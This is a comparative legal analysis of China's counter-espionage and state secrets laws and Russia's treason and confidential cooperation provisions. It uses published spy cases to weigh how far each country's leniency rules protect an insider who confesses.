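Under Article 38 of the Counter-Espionage Law, when a crime is suspected, the national or provincial secrecy department determines whether the material was a state secret or intelligence and how much harm its disclosure did. Officials can therefore decide how secret something was after it has been disclosed. The 2001 interpretation had already made these departments responsible for identifying secrets and their grade, and the 2023 law added intelligence and the assessment of harm. Since the sentence depends on the grade and the harm, the department's findings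 can largely determine how many years someone faces. Article 38 provides no way to challenge these findings, and the right to an official review covers administrative decisions, not these appraisals.

The 2023 revision looks less drastic for criminal cases when compared with the Criminal Law. Article 110 of that law contains no offence of going over to a spy organisation, although prosecutors could argue that someone who goes over has joined it. Article 111 still covers only state secrets and intelligence, not the "other documents" that legislators added to the Counter-Espionage Law. Judging by the wording, the additions mainly expand what the security service can investigate and punish on its own.

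It is also unclear what the "other documents" are. The law firm Allen & Overy, in *The revised PRC Counter-Espionage law* (2023), reads the new wording as a warning about unmarked items, but the Supreme People's Court had dealt with those in 2001. Unpublished material that bears on national security and interests already counted as intelligence. If the new wording covers anything more, it must be mostly public material that no rule requires anyone to keep private. The drafters may not have intended this, since Wang described the change only as a "moderate" expansion, and laws often contain overlapping terms.

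Courts could impose long sentences even when no state secret was involved. In a 2025 briefing, CISTEC described a woman of Japanese nationality who served six years for espionage in China, although the information was not a state secret. Six years fits the lower sentencing range of Article 110, which does not require a state secret. The briefing also covered a Japanese man with a long career in the chemical industry who was sentenced to 12 years.

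### Sensitive employers and work secrets

The ministry could list the companies most likely to hold such information as priority organisations, which must vet, brief and interview their staff under the 2021 rules. CGTN (2021) reported that the ministry would notify listed organisations in writing and adjust the list regularly. The rules do not provide for publishing the list, so employees may have to infer from training sessions whether their employer is on it.

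The 2023 law gave this system a statutory basis. A listed organisation must name the departments and people responsible for guarding against espionage, physically isolate secret work and install technical defences. It must also check on former staff for a set period after they leave. An engineer who resigns before approaching a foreign government may therefore still be under the old employer's supervision.

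Under China's 2021 counter-espionage rules, in CISTEC's translation, the security service is to work with education and science authorities on briefings and return interviews for teachers, students and researchers who go abroad. Global Times described some companies where staff travelling to countries such as the United States and Britain had to report their destinations, agendas and meetings with foreigners. Their superiors and then headquarters had to approve the trip, and the companies took particular care over phones, laptops and USB drives.

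A tip can also lead officers to inspect an employer. They may enter the premises, question staff, examine documents and test networks on site or remotely, but they must announce the time and scope of a remote test. If an espionage case has occurred at the organisation, they can order it to correct its precautions and must check the result within 15 working days of receiving its report.

Legislators also revised the State Secrets Law in February 2024, and the changes took effect on 1 May. According to WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024), the revision kept the old definition of state secrets. Article 2, as given in LexisNexis' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), defines them as matters that have a vital bearing on national security and interests, that officials have identified through legal procedures, and that only a limited group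 may know for a set time.

The revision added protection for "work secrets", information that is not a state secret but would have an adverse effect if leaked. Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* notes that the term is not clearly defined. NBC Chicago quotes Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law at Yale, who calls the provision on work secrets "the most problematic" and fears that departments will apply the label too eagerly.

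Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* offers a milder reading. It argues that work secrets mainly concern government agencies and related bodies and do not extend to the general public or businesses. The term is not new, since a 2005 law already required civil servants to keep work secrets. On this reading, a private AI company would have no work secrets of its own, but it could hold some from a government contract. If such a document bore on national security and interests, it would fit the Supreme People's Court's definition of intelligence, because the rules forbid its publication. Someone who gave it to a foreign government could then be prosecuted under Article 111, even though it was never a state secret.

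New regulations under the State Secrets Law took effect on 1 September 2024, according to China Justice Observer's *China Updates Regulation for State Secrets Law* (2024). They also provide for rewards to people who promptly report leaks or the illegal acquisition of state secrets, according to China Daily's *China unveils rules for implementing law on guarding state secrets*.

As far as published texts show, the definition of espionage has not changed since 2023. Article 4, which contains the definition, was the same when akxw.cn (2026), a Chinese newspaper site, reprinted the Counter-Espionage Law on 15 April 2026. In September 2026, the Commerce Ministry invoked the law in response to the CIA deputy director's remarks about Chinese companies. China Daily's *China firmly against US espionage activities* (2026) reports that the ministry said China had "sufficient means" to respond under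 the law.

New trade secret rules that explicitly cover data, algorithms and code took effect on 1 June 2026 (Digital Watch, *China tightens controls on technology leaks with updated secrecy laws*, 2026). The rules protect companies rather than the state, but they could matter in an espionage case because an employee who breaks them has a harder time arguing that providing the information was legal.

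### Whether the law is too vague

Foreign governments and companies objected to the revision before it took effect. On 30 June 2023, the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center warned that the law was ambiguous enough for any documents, data, materials or items to count as relevant to China's national security. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2023) also noted that the law did not define key terms. Crowell & Moring's *China's Revised Counterespionage Law and Recent Actions Highlight Challenges for U.S. Companies* described the law's coverage as considerably wider than before and reported a concern that the term "agents" could be used to justify collecting data from foreign firms.

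Business groups worried about the law's effect on ordinary research. CISTEC quotes Michael Hart of the American Chamber of Commerce in China, who feared that the authorities would reclassify normal economic information as a security matter. China's commerce minister, Wang Wentao, told Japanese companies in July 2023 that there were misunderstandings about the law. His ministry then held a briefing for foreign chambers of commerce and 30 companies.

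The MSS replied on its WeChat account on 4 August. It argued that many countries have similar laws, though it named none, and that the revision targets spies rather than companies and people who work lawfully in China. Its main legal argument was that the clause on documents requires an unlawful act, so those who obey Chinese law have nothing to fear from it. The ministry added that the definition clarifies the boundary between legal and illegal conduct.

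The Chinese wording only partly supports the ministry. The clause lists four acts: stealing, spying out, buying and illegally providing. "Illegally" (*feifa*) comes after "buying" and directly before "providing". China Daily's English translation moves it forward, to "illegally purchasing or providing", which makes the clause look narrower. The Chinese word for buying, *shoumai*, often suggests bribery, so the drafters may not have meant to cover ordinary purchases. But a foreign consultancy that pays for market data cannot be sure of that from the text.

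Even for providing information, the ministry's argument depends on another rule that makes handing over the document illegal. If a secrecy or trade secrets rule forbids it, a careful person can find that out in advance. The ministry's explanation implies that providing the document is not espionage when no such rule exists. The clause would be much clearer if it included this limit, because an official's answer to reporters does not bind a court.

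The critics overstate some points as well. "Any documents" omits that the law requires a foreign connection and one of the four acts. The broad meaning of "agents" comes at least partly from the 2017 rules. The main phrase they object to, national security and interests, has been part of the Supreme People's Court's definition of intelligence since 2001, and neither the 2014 law nor its successor explains it. China Law Translate, a site Daum founded, rated the revision "Probably less consequential than some imagine", according to Vumetric. That seems right for the crimes and their sentences, but less so for the new fines and the exit bans on people who are not suspects.

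For a better idea of what the phrase covers, CISTEC suggests looking at the examples of "important data" in a recommended national standard. The MSS's publicity is another guide. To warn travellers, Japan's foreign ministry has compiled a list of cases that the MSS announced on WeChat. They include a man who photographed warships for a woman he had met on a dating app, and foreigners who collected plant specimens, seeds and insects in nature reserves and took them abroad. The list does not give the article of law that officials applied in each case, so the plant and insect collectors may have broken other rules. Even so, their inclusion in the MSS's publicity is a reason to doubt that the boundary is clear.

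## Two recruited insiders in China, one spared and one sentenced to death

In June 2026, the MSS published the story of a defence researcher surnamed Zhang, who had passed information about Chinese research to a foreign intelligence service and escaped punishment. Five months later, another state body announced that a court had sentenced an official surnamed Ma to death for spying. Both men had met a friendly foreigner while working abroad, accepted an offer of paid work and signed a cooperation agreement. In Zhang's case, the MSS cited Article 55 of the Counter-Espionage Law, which lets the authorities spare people who confess.

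### A researcher who told his employer

According to the ministry's Chinese account, Zhang worked on a classified project during his doctorate in China and then took a postdoctoral post at a university abroad. There he met a foreigner called Bu, who claimed to be a project manager at an investment consultancy. Bu took him to dinner, gave him presents, arranged trips and praised his academic talent. He then invited Zhang to advise the firm and promised high fees. The questions were academic and in Zhang's field, so he agreed and signed a contract.

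Shortly before the post ended, Bu learned that Zhang would be joining a defence employer in China. Bu introduced a colleague called Mai, supposedly in charge of the firm's Chinese business, and asked Zhang to keep working with them. The two men now asked about Zhang's earlier research and even the progress of certain secret projects. Zhang felt bound by the friendship and the contract, so he gave them some internal information from his doctoral years.

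Bu and Mai stayed in touch with Zhang after he returned to China and started the defence job. In one casual conversation, they suddenly asked how research was going on a core component of a piece of equipment. Zhang felt uneasy, changed the subject and soon ended the conversation. His employer had given him counter-espionage training several times, and he began to doubt that the two men were consultants. He responded without enthusiasm, hoping the arrangement would lapse. They reassured him and pressed him to continue, but he kept refusing and they gave up.

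Zhang told his employer about all this during one of its routine one-to-one talks with staff, and the employer informed the security service at once. Investigators found that Bu and Mai both worked for a foreign intelligence agency, which had marked Zhang as a target from the time he arrived abroad. The security service decided not to pursue him. The ministry gave four grounds, which Global Times' *Defense industry employee spared from prosecution after voluntarily reporting foreign spy recruitment* (2026) also lists in English:

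- He reported the matter voluntarily.
- While he was abroad, he did not know who Bu and Mai really were.
- He broke off contact once he became suspicious.
- The information he had disclosed had not caused serious harm.

Some of these grounds rest on a generous reading of the facts. Zhang spoke up in a meeting that his employer had arranged, after the contact had ended. He also had no control over the fourth ground, because the harm depended largely on what the foreign agency did with his information. Someone in his position has to decide whether to confess without knowing how much damage investigators will find.

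The ministry did not disclose how long Zhang waited before he spoke, how much the firm had paid him, or whether he had to give the money back. The word "attempt" in the English headline understates the case, because Bu and Mai had succeeded in recruiting Zhang for a time and had obtained information from him under a signed contract.

### What Article 55 promises

The first of Article 55's two paragraphs applies to anyone who commits espionage and then surrenders voluntarily or performs meritorious service, which in Chinese criminal law usually means exposing other people's crimes or supplying important leads. The authorities may reduce or waive that person's punishment. If the service is major, the person receives a reward.

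The second paragraph applies to people who were coerced or tricked abroad into joining a spy organisation or a hostile organisation and acting against China's security. The authorities may decide not to pursue them if they promptly give a truthful account and show repentance. They can confess to a Chinese embassy or other mission while still abroad. Once back in China, they can go to the security service directly or through their employer, as Zhang did.

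The reward for major service is the only firm promise in either paragraph. China Daily's English text uses "shall" for the reward and "may" for every form of leniency. The article does not fix the amount of the reward or define "major". It also does not exempt people who earn the reward from punishment, so a court could in principle imprison someone the state had rewarded.

Everything else depends on officials. A person can surrender, tell the whole truth and repent, and still go to prison. The article sets no deadline for a "prompt" confession and no test for repentance. It also doesn't specify who decides or provide a way to ask for a decision before confessing. The security service decided Zhang's case, so there is no court judgment for others to cite. Russia's Criminal Code contains a comparable exemption with its own conditions.

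This discretion stops insiders from selling secrets for years and counting on a late confession. But the uncertainty also discourages people who want to stop, because they must give the security service the evidence against them before they know how the service will use it.

They will probably lose the money as well, because Article 64 lets the service recover payments made by a spy organisation and makes no exception for people who confess. Those who go on to help investigators can request protection under Article 46 if this puts them or close relatives in danger. Article 47 provides for resettling people who have contributed to counter-espionage work.

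The second paragraph covers people who were coerced or lured by deception (*youpian*) into joining. China Daily translates *youpian* as "induced", which makes the paragraph look broader than it is, because a large sum of money could also induce someone. Zhang thought he was advising a consultancy, so he could say that Bu had deceived him. An engineer who answers a foreign reward offer knows that a foreign government is paying. If the engineer also replies from home, nothing has happened abroad, and only the first paragraph could help.

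It is unclear which paragraph the service applied to Zhang, because the ministry quoted both. Its conclusion refers to a lighter punishment or none, as the first paragraph does, but the decision not to pursue him and the point about what he knew abroad fit the second. If officials relied on the second, they counted his confession as prompt even though he had first come home, started a job and sat through several training sessions. If they relied on the first, timing was not a legal condition, and someone recruited inside China could hope for the same treatment.

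### An official who kept selling

The WeChat account Baomiguan published a post about Ma's case on 23 November 2026. CBS News' *Chinese official sentenced to death for spying and leaking "top secret" information* (2026) reports that the account is run by Gold Wall Press, a publisher linked to China's National Administration of State Secrets Protection. The post gives only Ma's surname and does not name his ministry or the countries involved. The Straits Times' *Chinese official sentenced to death for leaking secrets to foreign country* (2026) reports that Reuters could not independently verify the post.

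While Ma was posted abroad, he met an intelligence officer who used the name Kailin. According to Baomiguan's original post, Kailin asked for frequent meetings, supposedly to learn Chinese, and promised to pay for them. Kailin later steered their conversations to sensitive political topics and asked about the staff and work of China's mission in the country. Ma disclosed a good deal and handed over the mission's internal telephone directory.

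Kailin then introduced a colleague, Tang Zheng, who told Ma to join the foreign service and threatened to tell the Chinese government about his earlier disclosures if he refused. Ma gave in and signed a "cooperation document" with clauses on confidentiality and loyalty. He received a fixed monthly payment and a laptop for sending and receiving intelligence.

Tang's threat could work only because Ma feared what his own government would do to him. Yet the second paragraph of Article 55 covers much the same situation, allowing someone pressured abroad to join a spy organisation to confess to a Chinese mission. Ma might not have qualified fully, since nobody had forced him to hand over the directory. Baomiguan also gave no dates, so it is unclear which version of the law would have applied. But at that point Ma would have been confessing to handing over a telephone directory and having some indiscreet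 conversations, rather than to years of spying.

Instead, Ma continued spying after his posting ended. Following the foreign service's requests, he collected material from classified documents at work, then sorted it at home in the evening and sent it through a website. He met his contacts in China and abroad to collect his pay, with bonuses for good material. In all, he sent more than 100 reports containing 35 state secrets and received over 1 million yuan (about US$150,000).

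Ma's employers paid an average of roughly 10,000 yuan (US$1,500) per report. The US notice on North Korea offers up to $5 million for information, so a foreign reward offer on that scale would be far more generous.

The court convicted Ma of espionage, sentenced him to death, stripped him of political rights for life and confiscated all his property. Baomiguan counted 26 secrets in the middle grade, highly secret, nine in the lowest grade and none that were top secret, although CBS News used "top secret" in its headline. The judges evidently thought this volume of lower-grade material was serious enough for the death penalty.

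Baomiguan did not name the court or say how long Ma had spied, how officers caught him, when they arrested him, or whether the state had already executed him. A colleague may have reported him for a reward, or investigators may have traced the website, so his case cannot be used to judge whether reporting rewards work.

### Five differences at once

The table sets out what the Chinese authorities have published about the two men.

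| | Zhang | Ma |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Believed abroad that he was advising a consultancy | Agreed to work for a foreign intelligence service |
| Harm | Some internal information on research, with no serious harm so far | More than 100 reports, including 35 state secrets |
| Money | High fees promised, amount received unknown | Over 1 million yuan, in monthly pay and bonuses |
| Timing | Stopped after becoming suspicious | Continued after returning to China, until officers caught him |
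| Confession | Told his employer | No confession in the published account |

Zhang's position was better than Ma's on four of the five points and possibly on the fifth, money, so the two cases cannot show which factor decided the outcome. The factors also affect one another. A man who thinks he is working for a consultancy can be shocked into stopping when he learns the truth, and if he stops early he does less harm and has less to confess. Someone who knowingly joins a foreign intelligence service gets no such shock, and each report he sends makes confessing more dangerous.

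A court sentenced Ma, whereas the security service closed Zhang's case before it reached a court. Officials may also have considered things they did not make public, such as how useful Zhang was as a scientist or how much trust Ma's position carried.

Zhang's confession probably helped him. The investigation began with it, and the ministry listed it first among its reasons. But the ministry never said he would have gone to prison without it, and a confused researcher who had disclosed a little might have received only a small fine even without confessing.

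Other published cases show that knowing the recruiter is a spy does not by itself lead to a death sentence, even for an insider who earns a large income from leaking military technology. An aerospace engineer surnamed Zhu knew that his contact worked for a foreign spy organisation, according to a case summary that Soochow University posted in May 2026. He photographed many documents with equipment the organisation supplied, earned 596,400 yuan and received 15 years in prison. In October 2026 the MSS published an illustrated story about another man, who received ten years for leaking information to someone he knew was a spy.

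A former ministry official, also surnamed Zhang, is a closer match to Ma. The MSS published his case in September 2025. Nessuno tocchi Caino's *CHINA* (2025), from an Italian group that campaigns against the death penalty, describes how a foreign diplomat befriended him during a posting abroad and helped him with his work and private life. He was then blackmailed, as Ma was. He received a death sentence with a two-year reprieve, which Chinese courts normally commute to imprisonment. The amount of material, the men's conduct after arrest, or a change in policy between the two trials may explain why two men with nearly the same story faced very different prospects of survival.

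The first paragraph of Article 55 covers a person who knowingly sold secrets for a large sum and then confessed before anyone suspected them, but none of these cases shows how the authorities would apply it. Such a case would be the most useful one for anyone weighing a foreign reward offer.

### Why the state publishes these stories

Chinese courts usually publish nothing about state security cases. But the MSS and Gold Wall Press increasingly publicise arrests and use social media, films and comics to warn about spies, according to *China sentences an official to death for spying and leaking national secrets* (2026), an Associated Press report in The New Indian Express. Nearly everything the public knows about such cases therefore comes from organisations that want to influence people's behaviour.

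The Straits Times' *China sentences official to death for spying for foreign power* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes Ma's story as a warning to officials. It notes an earlier example, a former research institute employee surnamed Liu, whose death sentence the authorities disclosed in March 2025. Ma's story was briefly the top trending topic on Weibo. Such coverage competes with American publicity for the attention of potential informants. The five most-viewed videos on the CIA's YouTube channel are recruitment advertisements in Mandarin.

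Zhang's story is meant to reassure people who have already made a mistake, such as researchers who took consulting work abroad and now have doubts about the client. Its Chinese headline describes a man who fell into a spy's trap and "rescued himself". The story also gives employers a reason to take their training and staff interviews seriously. Hong Kong China News Agency has carried a similar story about a travel blogger who was forced to accept a spying task while abroad, reported it promptly after returning, and faced no action.

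Three days after the post about Ma, the MSS drew both lessons in one article. Global Times' *China's MSS exposes foreign espionage cases involving online romance, job offers* (2026) summarises its three cases. One man photographed military sites for a woman he had met online, and another took such photographs for 500 yuan an assignment. The authorities took legal action against both. In the third case, an online acquaintance sent a taxi driver to fetch a laptop from a secret facility. The driver became suspicious when guards stopped him and reported the matter at once.

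Stories like these encourage confessions only if people believe them, so the MSS has a good reason to treat the people in them well. It has much less reason to publish cases in which people confessed and still received long sentences. An insider therefore cannot estimate the odds of leniency from the published cases, however many there are.

The post about Ma also offered little help to people already in his position. Baomiguan urged officials to stay vigilant, keep discipline and choose their friends carefully, but it mentioned neither Article 55 nor any way to confess. An official whom a foreign service is blackmailing could read it and conclude, as the blackmailer wants him to, that only silence will keep him alive.

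## Russia's treason articles and the exemption for those who report themselves

Russia makes a firmer promise than China to a recruited insider who confesses. Article 55 of the Chinese law leaves leniency to officials' discretion, while a note in Russia's Criminal Code exempts the insider from criminal liability if they meet its conditions. The note is attached to the article on treason, which now covers far more than selling secrets and carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The lesser offence of confidential cooperation has its own exemption with different conditions, so an insider's chances of exemption depend on which offence the FSB charges.

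### What counts as treason

Article 275 of the Criminal Code applies only to Russian citizens. A public notice from the local government of Neya, *Conditions of Criminal Liability for Treason* (2025), divides it into four forms:

- **Espionage.** Article 276 defines this as collecting or passing on state secrets for a foreign recipient, or gathering other information on a foreign intelligence service's instructions for use against Russia's security.
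- **Disclosing a state secret** to a foreign state, an international or foreign organisation, or their representatives. The offender must have received the secret in confidence or learned it through service, work, study or another route named in law.
- **Siding with the enemy.**
- **Assistance**, whether financial, material, advisory "or other", to any of those foreign recipients in activity directed against Russia's security.

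Legislators assembled this list in stages.

| Date | Change to Article 275 | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Original text: espionage, disclosing a state secret, or other assistance to a foreign state or organisation in hostile activity against Russia's external security | 12 to 20 years |
| November 2012 | "Hostile" and "external" removed; international organisations added; financial, material and advisory help named | 12 to 20 years |
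| July 2022 | Siding with the enemy added | 12 to 20 years |
| April 2023 | No new conduct | 12 to 20 years, or life |
| December 2024 | Siding with the enemy extended to civilian work for the enemy | 12 to 20 years, or life |

The 2012 change matters most to people who deal with foreigners in peacetime. Until then, prosecutors had to link the help to hostile activity against Russia's external security. According to Mikhailov (2024), in *Object of High Treason and Its Significance for the Qualification of Crimes*, the draft gave the constitutional order, sovereignty and territorial integrity as examples of the new term "security", but the drafters cut them as superfluous. No Russian law defines "security of the Russian Federation", and Mikhailov, who works at a legal institute attached to the government, concludes that it covers nearly every vital interest of Russian society, including economic,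 environmental and information security, and even traditional moral values.

Senators who voted for the 2012 amendments denied that they were dangerous. One of them told The Moscow Times (2012) that the new text only made the definition of treason clearer. Andrei Klishas, who headed the upper house's legal committee, said that it would not criminalise help to organisations such as the United Nations. However, the treason article makes no exception for the United Nations or any other international body, and courts do not have to follow Klishas's assurance. President Vladimir Putin had promised to reconsider the changes in case they made the definition too broad, but he signed them, according to JURIST's *Putin signs legislation broadening definition of treason* (2012).

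The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, asked Russia to word its treason law more precisely. It also warned that this law and Russia's foreign-agent laws together discouraged free expression and association (Venice Commission, 2014). Russia left the Council of Europe in 2022, and its legislators have since widened the treason article twice.

The first of those changes came in Federal Law No. 260-FZ (2022), which Putin signed on 14 July 2022, less than five months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It defined siding with the enemy as fighting in forces that directly oppose Russia. The same law created Article 283.2, which affects insiders even if they never contact a foreigner. Citizens who hold or once held clearance for state secrets can go to prison for up to three years if they leave Russia knowing that the state has restricted their right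 to do so. Like the Chinese exit bans, this weakens any foreign promise of asylum. The article also sets a sentence of up to four years for illegally sending material containing state secrets out of Russia, if no more serious offence applies.

Nine months later, legislators raised the maximum sentence for treason from 20 years to life, and Putin signed the bill on 28 April 2023 (Interfax, *Putin signs bill on life imprisonment for treason*). The minimum stayed at 12 years. China's minimum for ordinary cases of spying for a foreign agency is ten years, though its courts can also impose the death penalty.

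The December 2024 amendment extended siding with the enemy to include voluntary participation in the work of the enemy's authorities, institutions, enterprises or organisations, if that work is knowingly directed against Russia's security. TASS's *Putin signs law on increased penalties for armed mutiny* reports that the law defines an enemy as a state or organisation that directly opposes Russia in an armed conflict or other armed action. This most naturally means Ukraine, but Meduza's *Widening the net* points out that Russian investigators might apply it to NATO countries that help the Ukrainian army. Vasily Piskaryov, a senior member of the lower house, suggested before the vote that even applying for a NATO civil society grant could count as treason.

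### Help that involves no secret

The words "state secret" appear in Article 275 only in the part on disclosure. Assistance is a separate alternative with no such condition, so a prosecutor who relies on it need not show that the defendant knew, held or passed on any secret. Almost any kind of help can qualify, because the list of types of assistance includes the words "or other". The notice from the local government of Neya gives as examples money, equipment, consulting, sheltering foreign agents, and providing photographs and locations of military sites.

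Courts have convicted people under the clause for a donation alone. EUAA's *Treason*, a country report by the European Union's asylum agency, describes a man whom a Moscow court sentenced to 13 years in November 2024 for giving 50 euros to the Ukrainian military. In August 2025 another man received 15 years for donating $500 to Come Back Alive, a Ukrainian foundation, in the first days of the invasion. He had since returned to Russia from abroad. Both sentences exceeded the 12-year minimum.

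The prosecution must still prove the purpose of the help. The foreign recipient must be engaged in activity directed against Russia's security, and Mikhailov maintains that the offender must act with direct intent. The first point is easy to prove if the recipient is an army at war with Russia, but it would be harder if the recipient were a foreign inspectorate that checks compliance with an AI agreement. A Russian engineer who sent the inspectorate electricity records might argue that checking an agreement threatens nobody, particularly if Russia had signed it. A prosecutor could answer that exposing a secret state project harms economic or military security, and nothing in the article's wording rules out that argument.

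The Russian clause is therefore broader than its nearest Chinese equivalent, Article 111 of the Criminal Law, which covers only state secrets and unpublished intelligence. In Russia, handing over a public document or giving an hour of advice could be treason if it counted as help.

### Confidential cooperation, element by element

Article 275.1 catches people who have not yet given any help. The July 2022 law sets out an offence with six elements:

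1. The offender is a Russian citizen.
2. They establish and maintain a relationship of cooperation.
3. The relationship is confidential.
4. The other party represents a foreign state, or an international or foreign organisation.
5. The purpose is to assist that party in activity knowingly directed against Russia's security.
6. The conduct does not amount to treason under Article 275.

In practice the second element is easy to prove, even though the text says "establish and maintain" rather than "establish or maintain". *Treason‑lite* (2025), an investigation by the independent Russian news outlet Mediazona, quotes a verdict in which the court required only contact and "consent to cooperate". The law does not define "confidential", and nearly all private correspondence is confidential in the ordinary sense. The fifth element includes the word "knowingly", which the treason article's clause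 on assistance lacks, so on paper the lesser offence is more explicit about what the defendant must have understood.

The prosecution usually proves the link to a foreign intelligence agency with documents that the defence cannot test. According to Mediazona, the FSB supplies a classified memo that ties the defendant's contact to the agency. If the defendant passed on information, experts assess its sensitivity in a secret opinion. Yevgeny Smirnov, a lawyer with the human rights group Department One, says that defence lawyers cannot commission an independent opinion.

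The offence carries three to eight years in prison. A court can add a fine of up to one million roubles or up to three years of the offender's income, and up to two years of restricted freedom after release. Courts also confiscate the proceeds of the offence. Nika Novak, a journalist in the Siberian city of Chita, wrote for a regional project of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, a broadcaster funded by the United States. A court sentenced her to four years and confiscated half a million roubles she had earned from her articles. Her work was meant for publication, so it was not espionage in the ordinary sense.

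Published accounts disagree about when Article 275.1 appeared and how low its sentences go. ateo.digital's *Article 275.1 of the Criminal Code* dates it to December 2022, but the statute shows that the lower house passed it on 6 July 2022, the upper house approved it on 8 July and Putin signed it on 14 July. Dosh's *A Dagestani resident will be tried under the article on "confidential cooperation"*, a report on a 24-year-old system administrator, also gives July. The five-month difference could decide a case, because a court cannot apply the article to contacts that ended before it took effect.

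The sources also disagree on the minimum sentence. On the day of the upper house's vote, TASS's *Russian Federation Council backs bill to punish defection during armed conflict* reported a range of two to eight years, but the signed text has three to eight. TASS also described a definition that limited "foreign or international organisations" to those acting for a foreign intelligence service and to private military and intelligence companies. The signed article has no such definition. TASS was probably working from an earlier draft. If so, that draft was much narrower than the law, and prosecuting Novak under it would have been difficult without claiming that her editors worked for foreign intelligence.

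Whether someone is charged with confidential cooperation under Article 275.1 or with treason depends on whether the contact led to any help, and on how investigators assess that help. Mediazona gives the example of a photograph of a tank, which might bring a charge of confidential cooperation, or of treason if coordinates are included. A person convicted of confidential cooperation can still be tried for treason. In one case from Crimea, a court overturned a woman's conviction so that she could stand trial on the more serious charge. The maximum sentence for confidential cooperation is four years shorter than the ordinary minimum for treason.

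### Foreigners and international bodies

Russia's treason law does not apply to foreigners, but they can be charged with espionage under Article 276, which carries ten to 20 years in prison. In July 2022 legislators added a wartime form of espionage, which covers passing the enemy any information that could be used against Russia's forces during an armed conflict, or collecting it for that purpose, even if it is not secret.

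Since December 2024, Article 276.1 has set a prison term of ten to 15 years for foreigners and stateless people who help the enemy against Russia's security in ways that do not count as espionage. The help can be financial, material, advisory or of another kind. Mediazona's *Espionage Light* (2025) found the first known use of the article in the records of a Moscow court, which in July 2025 ordered a man named Demidenko held in jail before trial. The article resembles the assistance clause in the treason law but applies only to help for an enemy in an armed conflict, while a Russian citizen commits treason by helping any foreign state or organisation against Russia's security. A foreign engineer in Moscow who advised a neutral country's government against Russia's security would therefore fall outside Article 276.1, though a Russian colleague could be charged with treason for the same advice.

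The foreign engineer might still be charged with confidential cooperation. Asia-Plus reported that the bill behind the December 2024 law proposed to extend Article 275.1 to foreigners and stateless people. When the lower house passed it, Piskaryov said that foreigners would now also be liable for confidential cooperation, according to Espreso's *Russian State Duma approves punishment for foreigners ‘aiding enemies’* (2024).

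A law of 31 July 2025 added confidential cooperation and aiding the enemy to the crimes that can end acquired Russian citizenship, according to a notice on kadm63.ru (2025). Someone who moved to Russia for a research job and became a citizen could lose that citizenship as well as serve a sentence.

Another offence, under Article 284.3, is helping to carry out the decisions of foreign state bodies, or of international organisations to which Russia does not belong. Legislators created it in April 2023, a month after the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Putin's arrest. The basic penalty is a fine of 300,000 to one million roubles or up to five years in prison.

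The operative text is narrower than the title. According to Interfax's summary, it covers only decisions to prosecute Russian officials for their official acts, or soldiers and volunteers for their service. An inspectorate's decision to investigate an undeclared data centre would not qualify. But if a foreign court charged a Russian official over the same data centre, an employee who supplied evidence to help carry out that decision could be liable.

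Under a second part added in April 2025, anyone who commits this offence for gain or hire faces a heavier penalty of up to seven years (Lopashenko, 2026, *Alarming Results of the Criminal Legislation Reform in 2025*). Courts can also confiscate the proceeds if the motive was gain, and someone acting for a foreign reward would have that motive almost by definition. In December 2025, Putin also signed a law against carrying out foreign criminal rulings in Russia. Some legal scholars thought it could undermine treaties to which Russia still belongs (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2025, *Putin signs bill banning implementation of foreign criminal court rulings in Russia*).

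### Two exemptions with different terms

The second note to Article 275 exempts a person from criminal liability for treason if they helped prevent further damage to Russia's interests, either by reporting to the authorities voluntarily and in time or in some other way. The exemption applies only if their actions involve no other crime. The note also covers espionage under Article 276 and the violent seizure of power under Article 278. It does not mention Article 275.1, which has its own note.

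| | Treason, Article 275 | Confidential cooperation, Article 275.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Report to the authorities | Voluntary and in time, though other ways of preventing damage also count | Voluntary and in time, with no alternative |
| Result required | The person helped to prevent further damage | None |
| Acts already done for the foreign side | Do not bar the exemption | Any act to carry out an assigned task bars it |
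| Other crimes | Must be absent | Must be absent |
| Effect | The person is free from liability | The person is free from liability |

Both notes use the Russian verb *osvobozhdayetsya*, "is freed". TASS wrote in 2022 that someone who reported confidential cooperation "may be" absolved, but the statute requires officials to exempt anyone who meets the conditions. Unlike a Chinese insider, a Russian one can therefore, at least in theory, cite a rule that entitles them to exemption.

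Officials still have wide discretion in applying the conditions, because neither note defines "in time". For treason, one can argue that a report is timely as long as it can still prevent some damage. Someone who had sold documents for a year could then still qualify by disclosing the channel before the next delivery. The note on confidential cooperation provides no similar test. If the supposed foreigner is an FSB officer, as in some of these cases, the authorities know about the contact from the start, and it is unclear whether any report could still be in time.

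Under the two notes, a person who did less harm could also be worse off. Suppose a foreign contact tests a Russian engineer by asking for a photograph of the outside of an office building, and the engineer takes it and then goes to the FSB. If the photograph counts as assistance, the offence is treason, and the engineer can be exempt by helping to prevent further damage. If it is too trivial to count, the offence is confidential cooperation, and the engineer has lost the exemption by carrying out a task. A sensible prosecutor might avoid that result, but the text does not require this.

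Breaking off contact is not enough for the second exemption, as the case of Yaroslav Kobzev, a construction worker from Lipetsk, illustrates. By his own account to Mediazona, he answered a stranger's offer of extra money in a work chat and received a photograph of a building to set on fire. He rang an acquaintance, who went to look at it and found cameras everywhere. The next day Kobzev wrote to the stranger that he would do nothing and would not write again. A court gave him nine years for confidential cooperation and for preparing a terrorist act. Any one of three things could have cost him the exemption: he had not told the authorities, the acquaintance's visit could count as a step towards the task, and the terrorism charge was another crime.

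The condition about other crimes is a particular problem for someone at a private company. An engineer who copies internal records for a foreign government may also break Article 183, on commercial secrets. Lopashenko reports that legislators toughened this article in June 2025, so that a prison term for one of its graver forms now starts at two years and the court can add a fine of up to five million roubles. Read literally, the treason note does not exempt someone who has committed another crime. A court might instead free the engineer from the treason charge and punish only the breach of commercial secrecy. The note does not settle which reading applies, and the engineer could face 12 years or more for treason.

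An argument for severity could help the engineer. Mikhailov contends that any other crime a citizen commits to help a foreign party against Russia's security is part of the treason, not a separate offence. The Supreme Court took this view in May 2023 for soldiers who break the rules of their service to help a foreign party. If courts applied it to commercial secrets, copying the records would be part of the treason, so there would be no "other crime" and the engineer could still claim the exemption. Mikhailov does not draw this conclusion, and an engineer would be unwise to rely on it.

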